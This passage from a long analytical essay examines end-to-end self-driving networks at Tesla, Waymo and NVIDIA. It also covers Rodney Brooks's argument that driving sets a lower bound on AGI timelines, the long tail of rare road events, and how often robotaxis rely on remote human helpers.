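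$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon\,(T - t + 1) = \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2} \le \varepsilon T^2$$

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved a bound of this form in 2010. Suppose a network makes ten decisions a second and errs once in 10,000 decisions. If one error didn't make others more likely, the network would make an average of 0.06 wrong decisions in a one-minute drive, which has 600 decisions. In the worst case, the average is about 18, and for a two-minute drive it is about 72. Real drives should go better than this because people also drift and correct themselves, so recordings of their driving include some recoveries. Still, an error rate that seems tiny for a single decision can be far too high for a whole journey.

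This also makes driving software hard to test. In an open-loop test, engineers show the network a recorded scene and compare its plan with what the human driver did next. The plan never moves the car, so errors can't build up. Elluswamy warns that a model may look excellent in such a test and then drive badly.

Results on the public benchmark nuScenes, a set of 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, can be misleading. Ego-MLP, a small network that receives the car's recent motion but no images, predicts the car's position up to three seconds ahead with an average error of 0.35 metres. VAD, which uses the cameras, has an average error of 0.37 metres. Hwang and colleagues, who report both figures, acknowledge that a system can solve many of the scenes just by continuing the car's previous path.

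In a closed-loop test, the network's actions change the images it receives next, so the test needs a real road or a simulator. Tesla trains its simulator on the same recordings as its driving policy. The policy learns to choose an action based on the state of the scene. The simulator, a world model, learns to predict the next state from the current state and an action, and generates it as video from all eight cameras. It can learn from poor driving as well as good because it only needs to predict the consequences. Engineers then connect the two, so that the simulator generates the images that result from each of the policy's actions and the policy responds to them.

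Elluswamy describes several uses for this loop. After an earlier version of FSD drove a little too close to a pedestrian at night, Tesla ran a newer version from the same starting point and found that it moved aside sooner. Engineers can also alter a recording, for example by making a car in the next lane cut in, without changing the rest of the scene.

Waymo (2026) announced a similar tool in February, the Waymo World Model, which it built on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind. The tool generates both camera images and lidar data. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* lists elephants and tornadoes among the situations it can simulate. Waymo attributes this ability to the huge and varied set of videos used to train Genie 3. Waymo's own recordings would contain few such situations.

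Simulation also makes reinforcement learning practical. In this method, the network tries actions, receives a score for the result and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. It can make mistakes in the simulator and learn to recover from them, which gives it practice in the situations that imitation leaves out. At Waymo, a separate program called the Critic supplies feedback for this training.

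Cao and colleagues first trained their model by imitation, then trained it further on its own outputs, rewarding good explanations, agreement between explanation and movement, and safe, smooth plans. After this second stage, the share of plans that came dangerously close to another road user fell from 6.9% to 3.7%, and the average distance from the human driver's path fell from 2.12 to 1.94 metres. But each attempt started from a recorded scene and lasted only about six seconds, so this was a limited test of whether the model could recover from its own earlier mistakes.

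A simulator can be wrong, and is most likely to be when the car leaves the path that was actually driven. In the simulator that Cao and colleagues used, other road users repeated their recorded movements whatever the car did. The researchers also excluded any incident in which the car strayed more than four metres from the original path, because the images might no longer be reliable. Elluswamy showed impressive clips from Tesla's simulator in 2025, including one six minutes long, but gave no figures for how often its predictions match what happens on the road.

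### Where the driving system's abilities end

Besides driving the car, Tesla's network can label objects, reconstruct a street in three dimensions and answer questions about the scene. A related network can generate minutes of realistic traffic video. These abilities are broader than the word "autopilot" suggests, but Tesla developed them to improve or check the driving, and the car can't use them for anything else.

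The main limit on what a self-driving network can do is how few controls it has. Tesla's network uses a single number for both the accelerator and the brake. However well it recognises plates, it can't load a dishwasher with outputs like these.

Elluswamy says Tesla's network also accepts written prompts, so perhaps an owner will be able to ask it to take the scenic route or park in the shade, but it will still only be driving. The network learned from examples of human driving and rewards for good driving, and that training gives no reason to expect it to be good at anything else.

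The network doesn't learn on the road, so the Tesla that went too close to a pedestrian couldn't give the next pedestrian more room until Tesla had trained a new version and sent it to the cars. Many driving models also have little short-term memory. Hwang and colleagues' model takes in at most four video frames, which they call a limitation because driving requires a longer memory.

Driving systems generalise between places. Elluswamy says that when Tesla first shipped its software in China, the network had not been trained on any Chinese data, and he showed it reversing along a mountain road to let an oncoming car pass. If the claim is right, the network had learned something about driving that is not specific to American streets. However, Tesla chose the clips, and he did not say how often drivers in China had to intervene. Even a perfect result would only show transfer from one kind of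 driving to another.

Most of these limits come from the outputs, data and rewards that engineers chose, and it isn't obvious that neural networks for driving must have them. Engineers who wanted a less narrow driving system could start from a model that already contains broad knowledge of the world.

### General models that learn to drive

Hwang and colleagues at Waymo built EMMA from Google's Gemini, a model that had already learned from text and images across the internet. They turned driving into a question-answering task. They gave EMMA camera images, a command such as "turn left", and the car's recent positions written as text. EMMA then produced the car's future positions, also as text, in a list of coordinates in metres.

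NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 is based on Cosmos-Reason, a vision-language model that NVIDIA had already trained further in physical common sense, partly with driving videos. To build Alpamayo-R1 from it, Cao and colleagues used driving data from more than 1,700 cities in 25 countries. This was combined with 700,000 video segments with explanations that connect each decision to its cause, such as slowing down because a car ahead is turning.

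The table gives the main comparisons from the two papers. Distances are errors in predicting where a human driver went, so lower is better. For the hard cases in the fourth row, only the best of six predictions counts, which makes the errors look smaller than they would on the road.

| System and test | What the researchers changed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMMA, nuScenes | Started from Gemini instead of random parameters | 0.37 m | 0.32 m |
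| EMMA, nuScenes | Added Waymo's own driving data | 0.32 m | 0.29 m |
| EMMA with extra driving data, five seconds ahead | Added written reasoning | 0.610 m | 0.543 m |
| Alpamayo-R1, hard cases, six seconds ahead | Added written reasoning | 0.994 m | 0.868 m |
| Alpamayo-R1, 75 simulated scenarios | Added written reasoning | Left the road in 17% (±3) | 11% (±2) |
| Alpamayo-R1, same scenarios | Added written reasoning | Close encounter in 4% (±3) | 3% (±2) |

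Only the top row directly tests whether general knowledge helps. The two versions of EMMA had the same design and driving data, but one started from Gemini, which had already learned from the internet, and the other was randomly initialised. The Gemini version was about 14% more accurate. However, the nuScenes training data covers only about six hours of driving, and prior knowledge helps most when training data is scarce. Waymo's internal planning data covers more than 200,000 hours. A network trained on all of it might gain much less from Gemini, or might gain only in situations so rare that they barely affect the average. The benchmark is also a weak test of scene understanding, because the randomly initialised version did slightly worse than Ego-MLP, which uses no cameras.

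In another test, Hwang and colleagues compared EMMA with Wayformer, a specialised system that Waymo had adapted for planning. When both were trained on the same dataset, EMMA's error five seconds ahead was 0.681 metres and Wayformer's was 0.628. EMMA did better than Wayformer only after training on Waymo's much larger internal dataset. Wayformer had an advantage because it received cleaned-up information about lanes and other vehicles, much of it from lidar, while EMMA had only camera images and the car's own history. It is impressive that EMMA came close, but what it had learned from the internet did not make up for lacking that information or more driving data.

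Written reasoning has more consistent benefits, though they may have little to do with general knowledge. In a separate experiment, Hwang and colleagues tested the parts of EMMA's reasoning one at a time. Naming the objects that mattered improved planning by 1.5%, and stating the driving decision improved it by 3.0%. Describing the weather, road and traffic in general terms made no difference. Combining all the useful parts improved planning by 6.7%.

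The NVIDIA results have a similar limitation. Both versions of Alpamayo-R1 in each comparison started from the same pretrained model, so the improvement shows the value of training the model to explain its driving. In the simulated scenarios, the version with reasoning left the road about eight times in 75, compared with about 13 for the version without. The difference in close encounters was well within the margin of error. Cao and colleagues also drove a test car through city streets without human intervention, but they don't report the distance. The model took 99 milliseconds to produce each plan, about the limit for real-time driving, including 70 to write the explanation.

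The strongest evidence that EMMA uses general knowledge would come from how it responds to things that driving datasets rarely contain. Hwang and colleagues show it slowing down for a squirrel, although nobody had trained it to detect squirrels. It may have known what a squirrel was from Gemini's training, or it may have learned from driving data to slow down for any small thing in the road. Researchers could find out which by testing the version that had never learned from the internet on many such scenes.

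Waymo uses the approach in its own system. The slow part of its model was trained with Gemini, and Waymo says that Gemini's knowledge helps this part understand rare situations. In an August post, Waymo (2026) says it leaves instantaneous control to the fast part, which works from the combined sensor data. Waymo's taxis therefore show that a model derived from a general one can be part of a working driverless car. Their safety record can't show how much that model contributes, because the cars also have lidar, radar and many years of specialised engineering.

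None of this makes a driving system general. Gemini could already write, translate and answer questions before Waymo trained it to drive, and it had learned to do so from internet data. Hwang and colleagues call one version of EMMA a "generalist", by which they mean a model that performs many tasks within driving, such as planning a path, detecting objects and mapping lanes. They tested it only on those tasks. Their results don't show whether it can still write a letter, and further training on a specialised task often damages a network's other abilities.

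Musk's route to AGI requires transfer in the opposite direction, from driving to other tasks. One could test for this by reversing the EMMA experiment, comparing how well a network trained on driving and one with random parameters learn the same unrelated task. The closest result in these papers comes from training EMMA on several tasks at once. Learning to plan a path alongside object detection improved its detection by 5.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, while learning to map lanes instead improved detection by only 1.6%. Learning to drive thus seems to have improved the model's vision, which is the kind of effect Tesla hopes to exploit in Optimus. But the objects were vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists on a street, seen from a car, so the experiment can't show whether the benefit would extend to other settings, such as a kitchen.

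The same distinction applies to Tesla's claim that its driving network can explain itself in plain language. Elluswamy did not say in his 2025 talk where this ability came from, but driving data alone is an unlikely source because records of steering and braking contain no words. If the network learned the ability from a model trained on general text, this is another case of general knowledge added to a driving system.

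## Rodney Brooks's argument from self-driving cars

Brooks's best-known argument about cars and AGI concerns dates rather than transfer. In April 2019, Musk told investors that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Around the same time, Chris Urmson said that driverless cars would join the traffic gradually over the next 30 to 50 years. Urmson had good reason to be optimistic, since he had led Google's self-driving project before it became Waymo and was now running the driverless-car start-up Aurora. In his May 2019 blog post *AGI Has Been Delayed*, Brooks argued that if driverless cars were so far away, AGI must be at least as far away, because a machine with human-level general intelligence would be able to drive.

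### Driving as a lower bound

Let $T_{\text{drive}}$ be the date when a machine can first drive everywhere a person can, and $T_{\text{AGI}}$ the date when AGI first exists. If any AGI could drive, AGI can't come before driving does. If driving is at least 30 years away from 2019, then

$$T_{\text{AGI}} \;\ge\; T_{\text{drive}} \;\ge\; 2019 + 30 = 2049$$

Urmson's upper figure of 50 years moves the bound to 2069. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject either the claim about AGI or the claim about driving.

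One commenter doubted that an AGI could drive, since driving seems closer to reflex than to reasoning. Brooks replied that a system unable to do what humans can be taught to do is less general than a human, so it isn't an AGI. An AGI might need lessons first, as people do, but that would shift the bound by weeks or months, not decades.

The inequality also limits what anyone can consistently believe about the two dates. For any year $t$,

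$$P(T_{\text{AGI}} \le t) \;\le\; P(T_{\text{drive}} \le t)$$

If an AGI could drive, someone who thinks there is a 20% chance of a car that can drive anywhere by 2035 can't consistently think there is a 50% chance of AGI by then. But they could resolve the inconsistency by changing either estimate. A person with strong evidence for AGI by 2030 could use it to conclude that Urmson was too pessimistic. Brooks trusted Urmson because of Urmson's experience, which was sensible in 2019 but not logically required.

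The argument doesn't imply that AGI would soon follow once driving was solved. If Tesla sold a car next year that could drive every road on Earth, the earliest date the argument allows for AGI would move to next year, but AGI could still be centuries away. The news would be weak evidence that AGI was near. Suppose someone had given AGI a 2% chance by 2030 and unlimited driving a 50% chance. On learning that driving was solved, they would rule out the half of possible futures in which it wasn't, none of which contained AGI, so their estimate for AGI would double to 4%.

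Brooks used the bound against several forecasts. In a survey at a 2018 conference on human-level AI, 37% of respondents expected it within five to ten years, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil expected it by 2029. Both forecasts conflict with a bound of 2049. Brooks also called the 18 experts who gave dates for a book by Martin Ford "wildly optimistic" on average. But their average was 2099, 30 years after the end of Urmson's range, so the bound is no reason to reject it. To reject it, Brooks has to rely on his further belief that driving is a "very low bound", meaning that AGI will come long after it, and he doesn't defend this belief in the post. His own answer in Ford's book was 2200, and he has since changed it to 2300, a year he says he chose to show how inane it is to put a date on understanding intelligence.

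### What Brooks did not claim

The post states that a self-driving car doesn't need human-level general intelligence, but some readers took it to mean that cars won't drive themselves until AGI arrives. When a commenter wrote in agreement that the lack of AGI was holding back self-driving cars, Brooks replied that he had not said this, and that his argument didn't depend on whether it was true. Another commenter suggested that full autonomy would take an almost complete AGI. Brooks was "not so sure" that level 5 required it, though he added that he might be too optimistic.

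Brooks expects cities to modify their roads for driverless cars, which would let the cars do useful work before they reach level 5. Brooks (2017) also writes that AGI must be possible in principle but that humans may not be clever enough to build it.

Brooks's argument is stronger because he does not claim that level 5 driving requires AGI. If driving everywhere did require AGI, the two dates would be the same, and Musk could cite a car that drove everywhere as proof of AGI.

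Brooks has since moved closer to that position. His third law in *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence* is that unless designers restrict where an AI system works, it will meet a long tail of special cases that take decades to find and fix. He calls the fixes "AI-complete", which roughly means that each one requires a more powerful AI than the one it would repair. He says human drivers deal with a tornado or a sheet of styrofoam by using abilities unrelated to driving. An AI without such abilities would have to train for each of a million rare events. This barely leaves open the possibility of a self-driving car with narrow AI that has trained for all of them. If a car ever does drive everywhere, a critic of Musk who finds the third law convincing should be more impressed than Brooks was in 2019.

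### Forecasts of driving

Urmson's estimate is the weakest part of the argument, because he seems to have been estimating when driverless cars would be widespread, not when they would first be deployed. In an April 2019 Verge interview, *How long will it take to phase in driverless cars*, he expected small deployments within five years and then a phasing-in over 30 to 50 years. That June, according to Slashdot's *How Close Are We to Self-Driving Cars, Really?*, he told Slate that he expected a few hundred or a few thousand vehicles within five years, and driverless cars "everywhere" in 30 to 50.

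A commenter put several such quotations to Brooks and argued that Urmson's timetable for the technology was close to Musk's. Brooks accused him of "mining words" and insisted that Urmson meant level 5, with the early deployments confined to small, easy areas. He was right that a few thousand cars in chosen districts would not be level 5. He also had a point about "everywhere", since driverless cars can't fill every road until they can cope with every road. But the time until they are everywhere also includes the time it takes to build them, win permission for them and wait for people to scrap their old cars. If $T_{\text{spread}}$ is the date when driverless cars are everywhere, then

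$$T_{\text{drive}} \;\le\; T_{\text{spread}}$$

A late $T_{\text{spread}}$ is therefore compatible with an early $T_{\text{drive}}$, and places no lower bound on AGI.

Brooks himself has given some of the best explanations of why self-driving cars are spreading slowly. In his 2017 essay, he pointed out that many cars sold that year would still be on the road in 2040. In a 2018 interview with Econlib, he imagined a driverless car that gets stuck while taking a 12-year-old to football practice. This raises the questions of whether the child may tell the car what to do and, if so, whether the child is driving. Legislators might need years to settle such questions even if the car drove perfectly.

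In his August 2026 essay *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks separates the time it takes to turn a research idea into a solid demonstration from the time it takes to deploy a product at scale. He says that people who jump between the two make badly wrong predictions. Brooks made that jump in his 2019 argument, when he used a figure for deploying cars to estimate when AGI would be invented.

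So the argument needs a forecast of when a machine will be *able* to drive anywhere, and Urmson's figure is not one. Without such a forecast, we know only that no car can do so yet. This implies that no AGI capable of driving exists yet, or at least that nobody has put one in a car. That is useful to know, but it doesn't justify the date of 2049.

Brooks's own forecast in the post was much more accurate. He had proposed on Twitter to count the Tesla taxis that, on 31 December 2020, were carrying paying members of the public to destinations they chose, without a human safety driver, on ordinary streets among human drivers. Musk's plan implied a million. Brooks predicted zero, and the AI investor Kai-Fu Lee also expected none. *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01* (Brooks, 2021) recorded that there were none. By then Musk had made two new predictions, of level 5 autonomy in 2020 and full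 autonomy in 2021, which also failed.

This prediction was clear and public, contradicted the head of the company, and came true, but it was short-range and covered only one company. If Brooks had predicted zero for the whole industry, whether he was right would have depended on his definition of "driverless". For example, Waymo opened a service to the public in Chandler, Arizona, in October 2020 with no one but passengers in the cars. Brooks refused to count it because Waymo kept remote overseers and would not say that each of them oversaw more than one car. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, a post from July 2026, he agrees to count services in which a remote human can intervene, because "the world has changed out from under me".

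Brooks still excludes Tesla there because, he says, all its taxis have a human driver inside or in a chase car behind. That is hard to reconcile with reports that Tesla had removed its Austin attendants six months earlier, unless a second car was following every taxi. He has therefore been accurate about how late Tesla's taxis would be and less accurate about what they have done since they arrived, but neither helps to estimate when AGI will arrive.

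### Whether an AGI would have to drive

The claim that any AGI could drive is true by definition if AGI means a system that can learn whatever people can learn. But some definitions, such as that of Hendrycks and colleagues, leave out physical skill. Under those definitions, a system could be an AGI without being able to drive, so the lower bound no longer holds.

This objection is weaker for driving than it would be for cooking. A car needs only steering and acceleration commands from its driver, which any computer can produce. The hard parts of driving are seeing, predicting and deciding, which are mental abilities by most accounts. A bodiless AGI might still be too slow to brake for a child, even if it matched a well-educated adult on every written test. NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 produces a plan in about a tenth of a second, whereas a large chatbot may take minutes to answer a hard question.

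Such a system might instead design a smaller, faster network to do the driving. If it did so quickly, self-driving cars would arrive soon after AGI, and Brooks's bound would be wrong by only a short time. But human engineers have worked on self-driving cars since the 1980s without producing one that can drive everywhere, so an AGI no more capable than they are might also take a long time.

Brooks can reply that a system that can't drive isn't AGI, and he is free to define the term that way. But he also drew a practical conclusion in the 2019 post, arguing that if AGI is a long way off, nobody can say anything sensible today about its benefits or dangers. A machine that could do most mental work but couldn't drive would change many lives whatever people called it, and we can't infer from the lower bound when such a machine will arrive.

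### Performance and competence

Brooks's other argument bears directly on whether a self-driving car is narrow. People judge one another's abilities from small samples. For example, a visitor to a foreign city who gets sensible directions from a stranger can reasonably expect the stranger to know how to pay on the bus. Brooks uses "performance" for what a person or machine has been seen to do, and "competence" for the wider ability that observers infer from it. The inference works well for people, but he thinks it goes very wrong for machines. He later made this point the first of his three laws of AI.

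Brooks's main example is a program that labels a photograph "people playing Frisbee in the park". A person who said this would also know roughly how far a Frisbee flies, whether anyone can eat one and whether a three-month-old baby can play. The labelling systems of 2017 could only label photographs and could not answer any of these questions.

*Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (Brooks, 2015) applies the same distinction to chess. Programs on ordinary laptops play better than any human ever has, but the programs Brooks describes can't explain why a type of move is good, so they can teach a beginner only by playing against them. He concludes that making such a program play better is not progress towards a machine with human competence at chess.

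People can make the same mistake about self-driving cars. A person who drives calmly across a busy city can almost certainly describe the journey, follow a policeman's hand signals, help a passenger with a suitcase and learn to drive a van. They had these abilities before their first driving lesson, or gained them through the same general understanding that helped them learn to drive. A network trained on recordings of driving may have none of these abilities, so people would have to test for each one separately.

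The words people use to describe machines make the mistake easier. Brooks borrows the term "suitcase words" from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky for words that people pack with many meanings. His list of verbs that mean much less for machines than for people includes "anticipate", "explain", "learn", "plan" and "see", all of which engineers use about cars. For example, before further training, NVIDIA's driving model often gave explanations that didn't match its planned movement, which a human driver trying to be honest would rarely do.

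Observers may also misjudge the machine's performance because people are quietly helping it. According to Brooks's second law, most successful AI systems have a human somewhere in the loop. A search engine can get by with mediocre results because the user picks the good ones, and a Roomba has a handle so that its owner can lift it out of trouble. Brooks claims in the same essay that remote staff helped the driverless cars in San Francisco every couple of minutes. If that is right, a passenger who admired how a car handled a blocked street may have been giving the car credit for a remote employee's decision.

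Brooks's Frisbee example is out of date, because a current chatbot that accepts images can label the photograph and answer all of his questions about it. He argued only that one ability is no evidence of the other, so a machine that has both doesn't refute him. But the chatbot's success fits Chollet's point that what a skill shows about a machine depends on how the machine acquired it. Waymo's EMMA might be able to answer some questions about Frisbees because it started from Gemini.

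The argument also weakens Brooks's own position. If success at one task reveals little about a machine's other abilities, so does failure. Concluding from a car stuck at a junction that AI must be hopeless at anything difficult is the human-style inference that Brooks warns against. His belief that driving is a "very low bound" looks like an example of it. Driving seems much easier than science and mathematics because most adults can learn it, but machines may not acquire these abilities in the same order.

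### The uneven order of progress

They haven't so far. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems that would defeat almost everyone who holds a driving licence. When the research institute Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version, and Epoch declared the set saturated, meaning too easy to be informative about the best systems. QbitAI (2026) reported this in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

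Robotaxis still needed human help with things that no human driver would find difficult. Brooks describes remote staff who tell Waymo's cars how to proceed, agents who answer passengers' calls, and gig workers who go out to shut doors that passengers have left open. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, so many cars sent requests for confirmation at dark traffic lights that the remote staff fell behind and the waiting cars added to the jams.

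The roboticist Hans Moravec described this pattern, now known as Moravec's paradox, in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He observed that computers could already do well at draughts and intelligence tests, but nobody could give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He explained that animals have been perceiving and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made them extremely good at it. Abstract reasoning is recent, and humans do it slowly and badly. People therefore misjudge which problems are hard. Seeing a kerb seems simple because it takes no conscious effort, although a large part of the brain works on it. A mathematician can write down each step of a proof, but nobody can describe how they see a kerb well enough for someone to program a computer to do the same.

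Brooks's inequality holds despite the paradox. If AGI has to include driving, it can't arrive before driving does, however good machines get at mathematics. But the paradox weakens the idea that AGI must come *long* after driving. If seeing and moving are the hard part, driving may be among the last human abilities that machines acquire, and AGI could arrive soon after it.

Driving doesn't fit the paradox neatly, though. Brooks recounts that in 1987, ten years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov, Ernst Dickmanns and his team in Munich had a van drive itself for 20 kilometres on a public motorway at 90 kilometres an hour. Ordinary driving came early, but the remaining cases have taken decades. Brooks made this point to a Tesla enthusiast who offered him a ride on the motorway from Natick to Boston. He replied that he knew how well the cars performed on average, but that edge cases were delaying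 deployment.

Part of the apparent gap between mathematics and driving therefore comes from different standards. A system that fails on one mathematics problem in 40 has saturated the benchmark, but a taxi that made a serious mistake at one junction in 40 would be too dangerous to use. A mathematician can also discard a bad proof and start again, which a car in traffic can't do. Different standards don't fully explain the gap, though, because people meet the standard for driving after a few dozen hours of practice, while most never learn research mathematics.

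Some people who expect AGI soon blame sensors for the slow progress of self-driving cars. For years Tesla used cameras of about 1.2 megapixels, so its software had to drive with something like poor eyesight. Waymo's lidar, by contrast, makes driving easier for its software than it is for a human. Tesla's trouble would then be evidence about its cameras, and only weak evidence about what neural networks can do. The lower-bound argument also assumes adequate sensors, because an AGI whose cameras were too poor couldn't drive safely, just as a brilliant person with very bad eyesight can't.

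Sensors probably explain some of Waymo's long lead over Tesla, but they don't explain as well why both companies have needed human help. Owners of newer Teslas, which have sharper cameras, must still watch the road. In the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's cars easily detected that the traffic lights were out, but they requested help because their software's confidence in what to do next was too low.

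## Whether driving anywhere would require general intelligence

Brooks's 2019 argument did not settle whether a car that could drive everywhere without human help would need general intelligence. According to the necessity claim, it would, because no narrow system could handle all the roads and conditions that people can.

In 2021 Musk came close to saying that driving anywhere would require general intelligence. In April he tweeted that "a major part of real-world AI has to be solved" before unsupervised driving could work generally, because people designed the road system for eyes and brains, according to Fox Business' *Tesla's Elon Musk on why self-driving cars are not mainstream yet*. In July he wrote that he hadn't expected the problem to be so hard, and that "nothing has more degrees of freedom than reality", as Gizmodo Australia reported. His explanation was partly an excuse, since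 Tesla had missed its 2018 and 2019 target dates, as The Independent recalled at the time. It is also a weaker claim than saying general intelligence is necessary, because by "real-world AI" he seems to have meant AI that sees and acts in physical surroundings, and a car might have a large part of that without being able to do algebra or write a letter.

### The long tail

The argument that driving anywhere would require general intelligence rests on the long tail, the many rare situations that together account for many of a system's failures. Brooks compares roads with chess, a closed world where no unknown piece ever appears, so programmers could handle special cases by using faster computers to search more moves. Roads are an open world where something new can always turn up, and he thinks more computing power won't help with that.

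In his 2022 public letter *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, Marcus argues that a system that learns from data looks much better than it is, because engineers have huge amounts of data about everyday driving and very little about rare events. His example is a Tesla that hit a $3 million jet parked at a mostly empty airport. Its owner had "summoned" the car, so it was driving itself to him or her with nobody inside. Tesla could collect examples of cars near jets, but Marcus compares such fixes to whack-a-mole, because solving one problem often creates another.

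The tail is so troublesome because it can contain a huge number of different rare events. Suppose, for illustration, that there are a million kinds of strange event, and each happens once in a billion miles. Together they would happen about once every thousand miles. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would meet about twelve of them, nearly all new to that driver. Engineers who prepared a car for a thousand kinds would have covered only 0.1% of these events.

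A fleet has an advantage over an individual driver, though, because every car can benefit from what one car encounters. At 200 million miles a year, roughly what Waymo's cars were driving in early 2026, a fleet would encounter nearly a fifth of the million kinds of event in one year and more than 60% in five. Real events vary more in frequency, and some are presumably much rarer than one in a billion miles. But even if the list of strange events never ends, how quickly failures decline as a fleet gains experience is an empirical question.

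Brooks is probably right that people use general abilities to handle such events, but a car may not need to. It can slow down and go around a mattress or a dead deer without identifying either. Driving anywhere would require general intelligence only if there are situations that no such simple response can handle. Two incidents in San Francisco in late 2025 look like good candidates.

### A power cut and a lorry

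On Saturday 20 December 2025, a small power cut that began in the late morning spread to large parts of the city by nightfall. At one point it affected 130,000 customers (Fortune, 2025). Traffic lights went dark at major junctions, police directed traffic at some of them, and the city's emergency department advised residents to stay at home.

Waymo's cars had a rule to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But some cars also sent requests for remote staff to confirm their decisions, and the staff fell behind. Videos showed cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so the staff might have had to free them in a particular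 order. Waymo eventually paused the service, had the cars pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

A person driving through the city would have seen dark shop windows and one dead signal after another, and concluded that the power was out. They would then have expected the next signal to be dark too, and would not have needed to check again at each junction. Waymo's remedy was to send its cars information about power cuts in the region, so that they would cross more decisively without having to infer the cause themselves.

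This fix, a feed of power-cut data, did not require general intelligence, so it was not "AI-complete" in Brooks's sense. Brooks calls the confirmation request a debugging feature that Waymo should have made unnecessary before it put so many cars on the road, and he expects Waymo to simply remove it. That criticism may be fair, but it describes an ordinary engineering mistake that is easy to repair, which does not fit his third law well.

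But the fix covers only one kind of problem. On 4 July 2026, when crowds gathered around the Golden Gate Bridge to watch fireworks, Waymo's cars caused traffic jams lasting several hours across the north side of the city, according to Brooks. An earthquake could be worse, because, as Smith points out, the cars would get no remote help if a disaster also cut off wireless communication.

The other incident happened outside Brooks's house in early November. He lives on a very steep street with parked cars on both sides, where two vehicles can rarely pass unless one pulls into a gap. A large FedEx lorry stood facing uphill, and its driver was moving a pallet weighing several hundred pounds onto the lift at the back. The load was nine feet long and stuck out beyond the side of the lorry. An empty Waymo came down the hill and was about to squeeze past on that side.

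Brooks ran up the slope and walked straight at the car until it backed away and pulled in. Within a minute it tried again, and he forced it back again. After a third attempt it stood still for a while, turned to about 45 degrees from uphill, paused for a few seconds, and then drove away up the hill. He infers that the car had requested help and someone in a control centre had told it where to go.

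Any human driver, Brooks says, would have turned around. It is worth spelling out what the driver would have needed to know:

- People who are unloading a heavy pallet take several minutes and may step sideways without looking.
- A lorry that faces uphill on a street like this will leave uphill, so waiting for it to come down is pointless.
- A man who walks at your car on purpose is probably warning you about something, and his reason will still hold a minute later.

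None of this is in a driving manual. The driver could also have opened a window and asked, but Brooks had no way to explain anything to the car.

Brooks says the car had not seen the FedEx driver at all, but he couldn't know that from the pavement. Its lidar may have detected both the man and the load, and the car might have stopped short of them if Brooks had stayed indoors. A crude rule might also have been enough, such as looking for another route when a pedestrian has blocked the way twice, which doesn't require knowing what a pallet is. But the same rule would let any prankster turn a taxi around, and telling a prankster from a worried neighbour takes some understanding of people.

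The lorry example therefore supports the necessity claim better than the power cut does. Even so, dealing with the lorry requires broad knowledge of how people and deliveries work, which vision-language models already have to some degree. A system could do it without being able to learn a new trade, an ability that most definitions of AGI require.

### Making the problem smaller

Companies that run driverless cars have mostly avoided the question of unrestricted driving by making the problem easier. A detailed map shows where the lanes are, even when the paint has worn off. Lidar measures the distance to objects that the software can't identify. A restricted operating domain keeps the car away from mountain tracks and blizzards. Marcus adds that roads also help, since people build them in much the same way from town to town. He thinks a household robot would need AGI "way beyond" what a car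 needs, because every home is different.

Brooks recommends this approach too, so he and the companies disagree mainly about what to call the result.

When all this fails, the car can stop or request help from a person. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes how Aurora, Urmson's company, combines the two in its driverless lorries. A lorry that meets something like an unusual road closure sends a request to a specialist, who supplies information or advice but can't steer or brake. If nobody answers, the lorry has to make itself safe, for example by pulling off the motorway.

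Stopping works only if the car stops in a sensible place. Smith argues that a system that pauses in a live lane when a human driver would not may belong at SAE level 3 rather than level 4. By that standard, the cars that stood in the road during the power cut were relying on people more than their level suggests.

Remote help also works only when there is time for it. A message between a Waymo car and its staff takes about 150 milliseconds each way in the United States and 250 from abroad, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). At 65 miles an hour, a car travels about 15 metres while it exchanges a question and answer with an overseas office, and nearly 150 more if the person there needs five seconds to look at the pictures. So the car has to react by itself to a sheet of styrofoam flying across a motorway, but it can ask for help with a problem such as a blocked street. This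 division suits narrow AI fairly well, because sudden dangers mostly require fast perception and braking, while situations that require understanding often leave a minute or two to think.

Motorways have given Waymo trouble although they are simpler than city streets, perhaps partly because cars go fast there and stopping is itself dangerous. Brooks reports that Waymo pulled back from motorways in May 2026 after several safety incidents, six months before the suspension in November.

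### How much help the cars get

If people solve the hard cases, a driverless taxi service still relies on the general intelligence of people outside the car. How much it relies on them depends on how often the cars need help. Brooks wrote in January 2026 that the companies don't publish how often this happens, but that it "is believed to be every few miles". In his essay on the three laws, he put it at every couple of minutes.

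In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies, including Waymo, Tesla and Aurora, how often remote operators assist their vehicles. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report from his office, says all seven refused to answer. Aurora said only that the frequency "varies".

Waymo disclosed that about 70 remote assistance agents are on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars that drive over four million miles a week. About half of the agents work in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in the Philippines, as reported in Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). With 70 agents on duty around the clock, they work a total of 11,760 hours a week, which limits how much help they can give.

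| If a car needs help once every | Requests per week | Longest average time per request, with no breaks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 miles | 1.3 million | 32 seconds |
| 5 miles | 800,000 | 53 seconds |
| 10 miles | 400,000 | 1 minute 46 seconds |
| 50 miles | 80,000 | 8 minutes 49 seconds |

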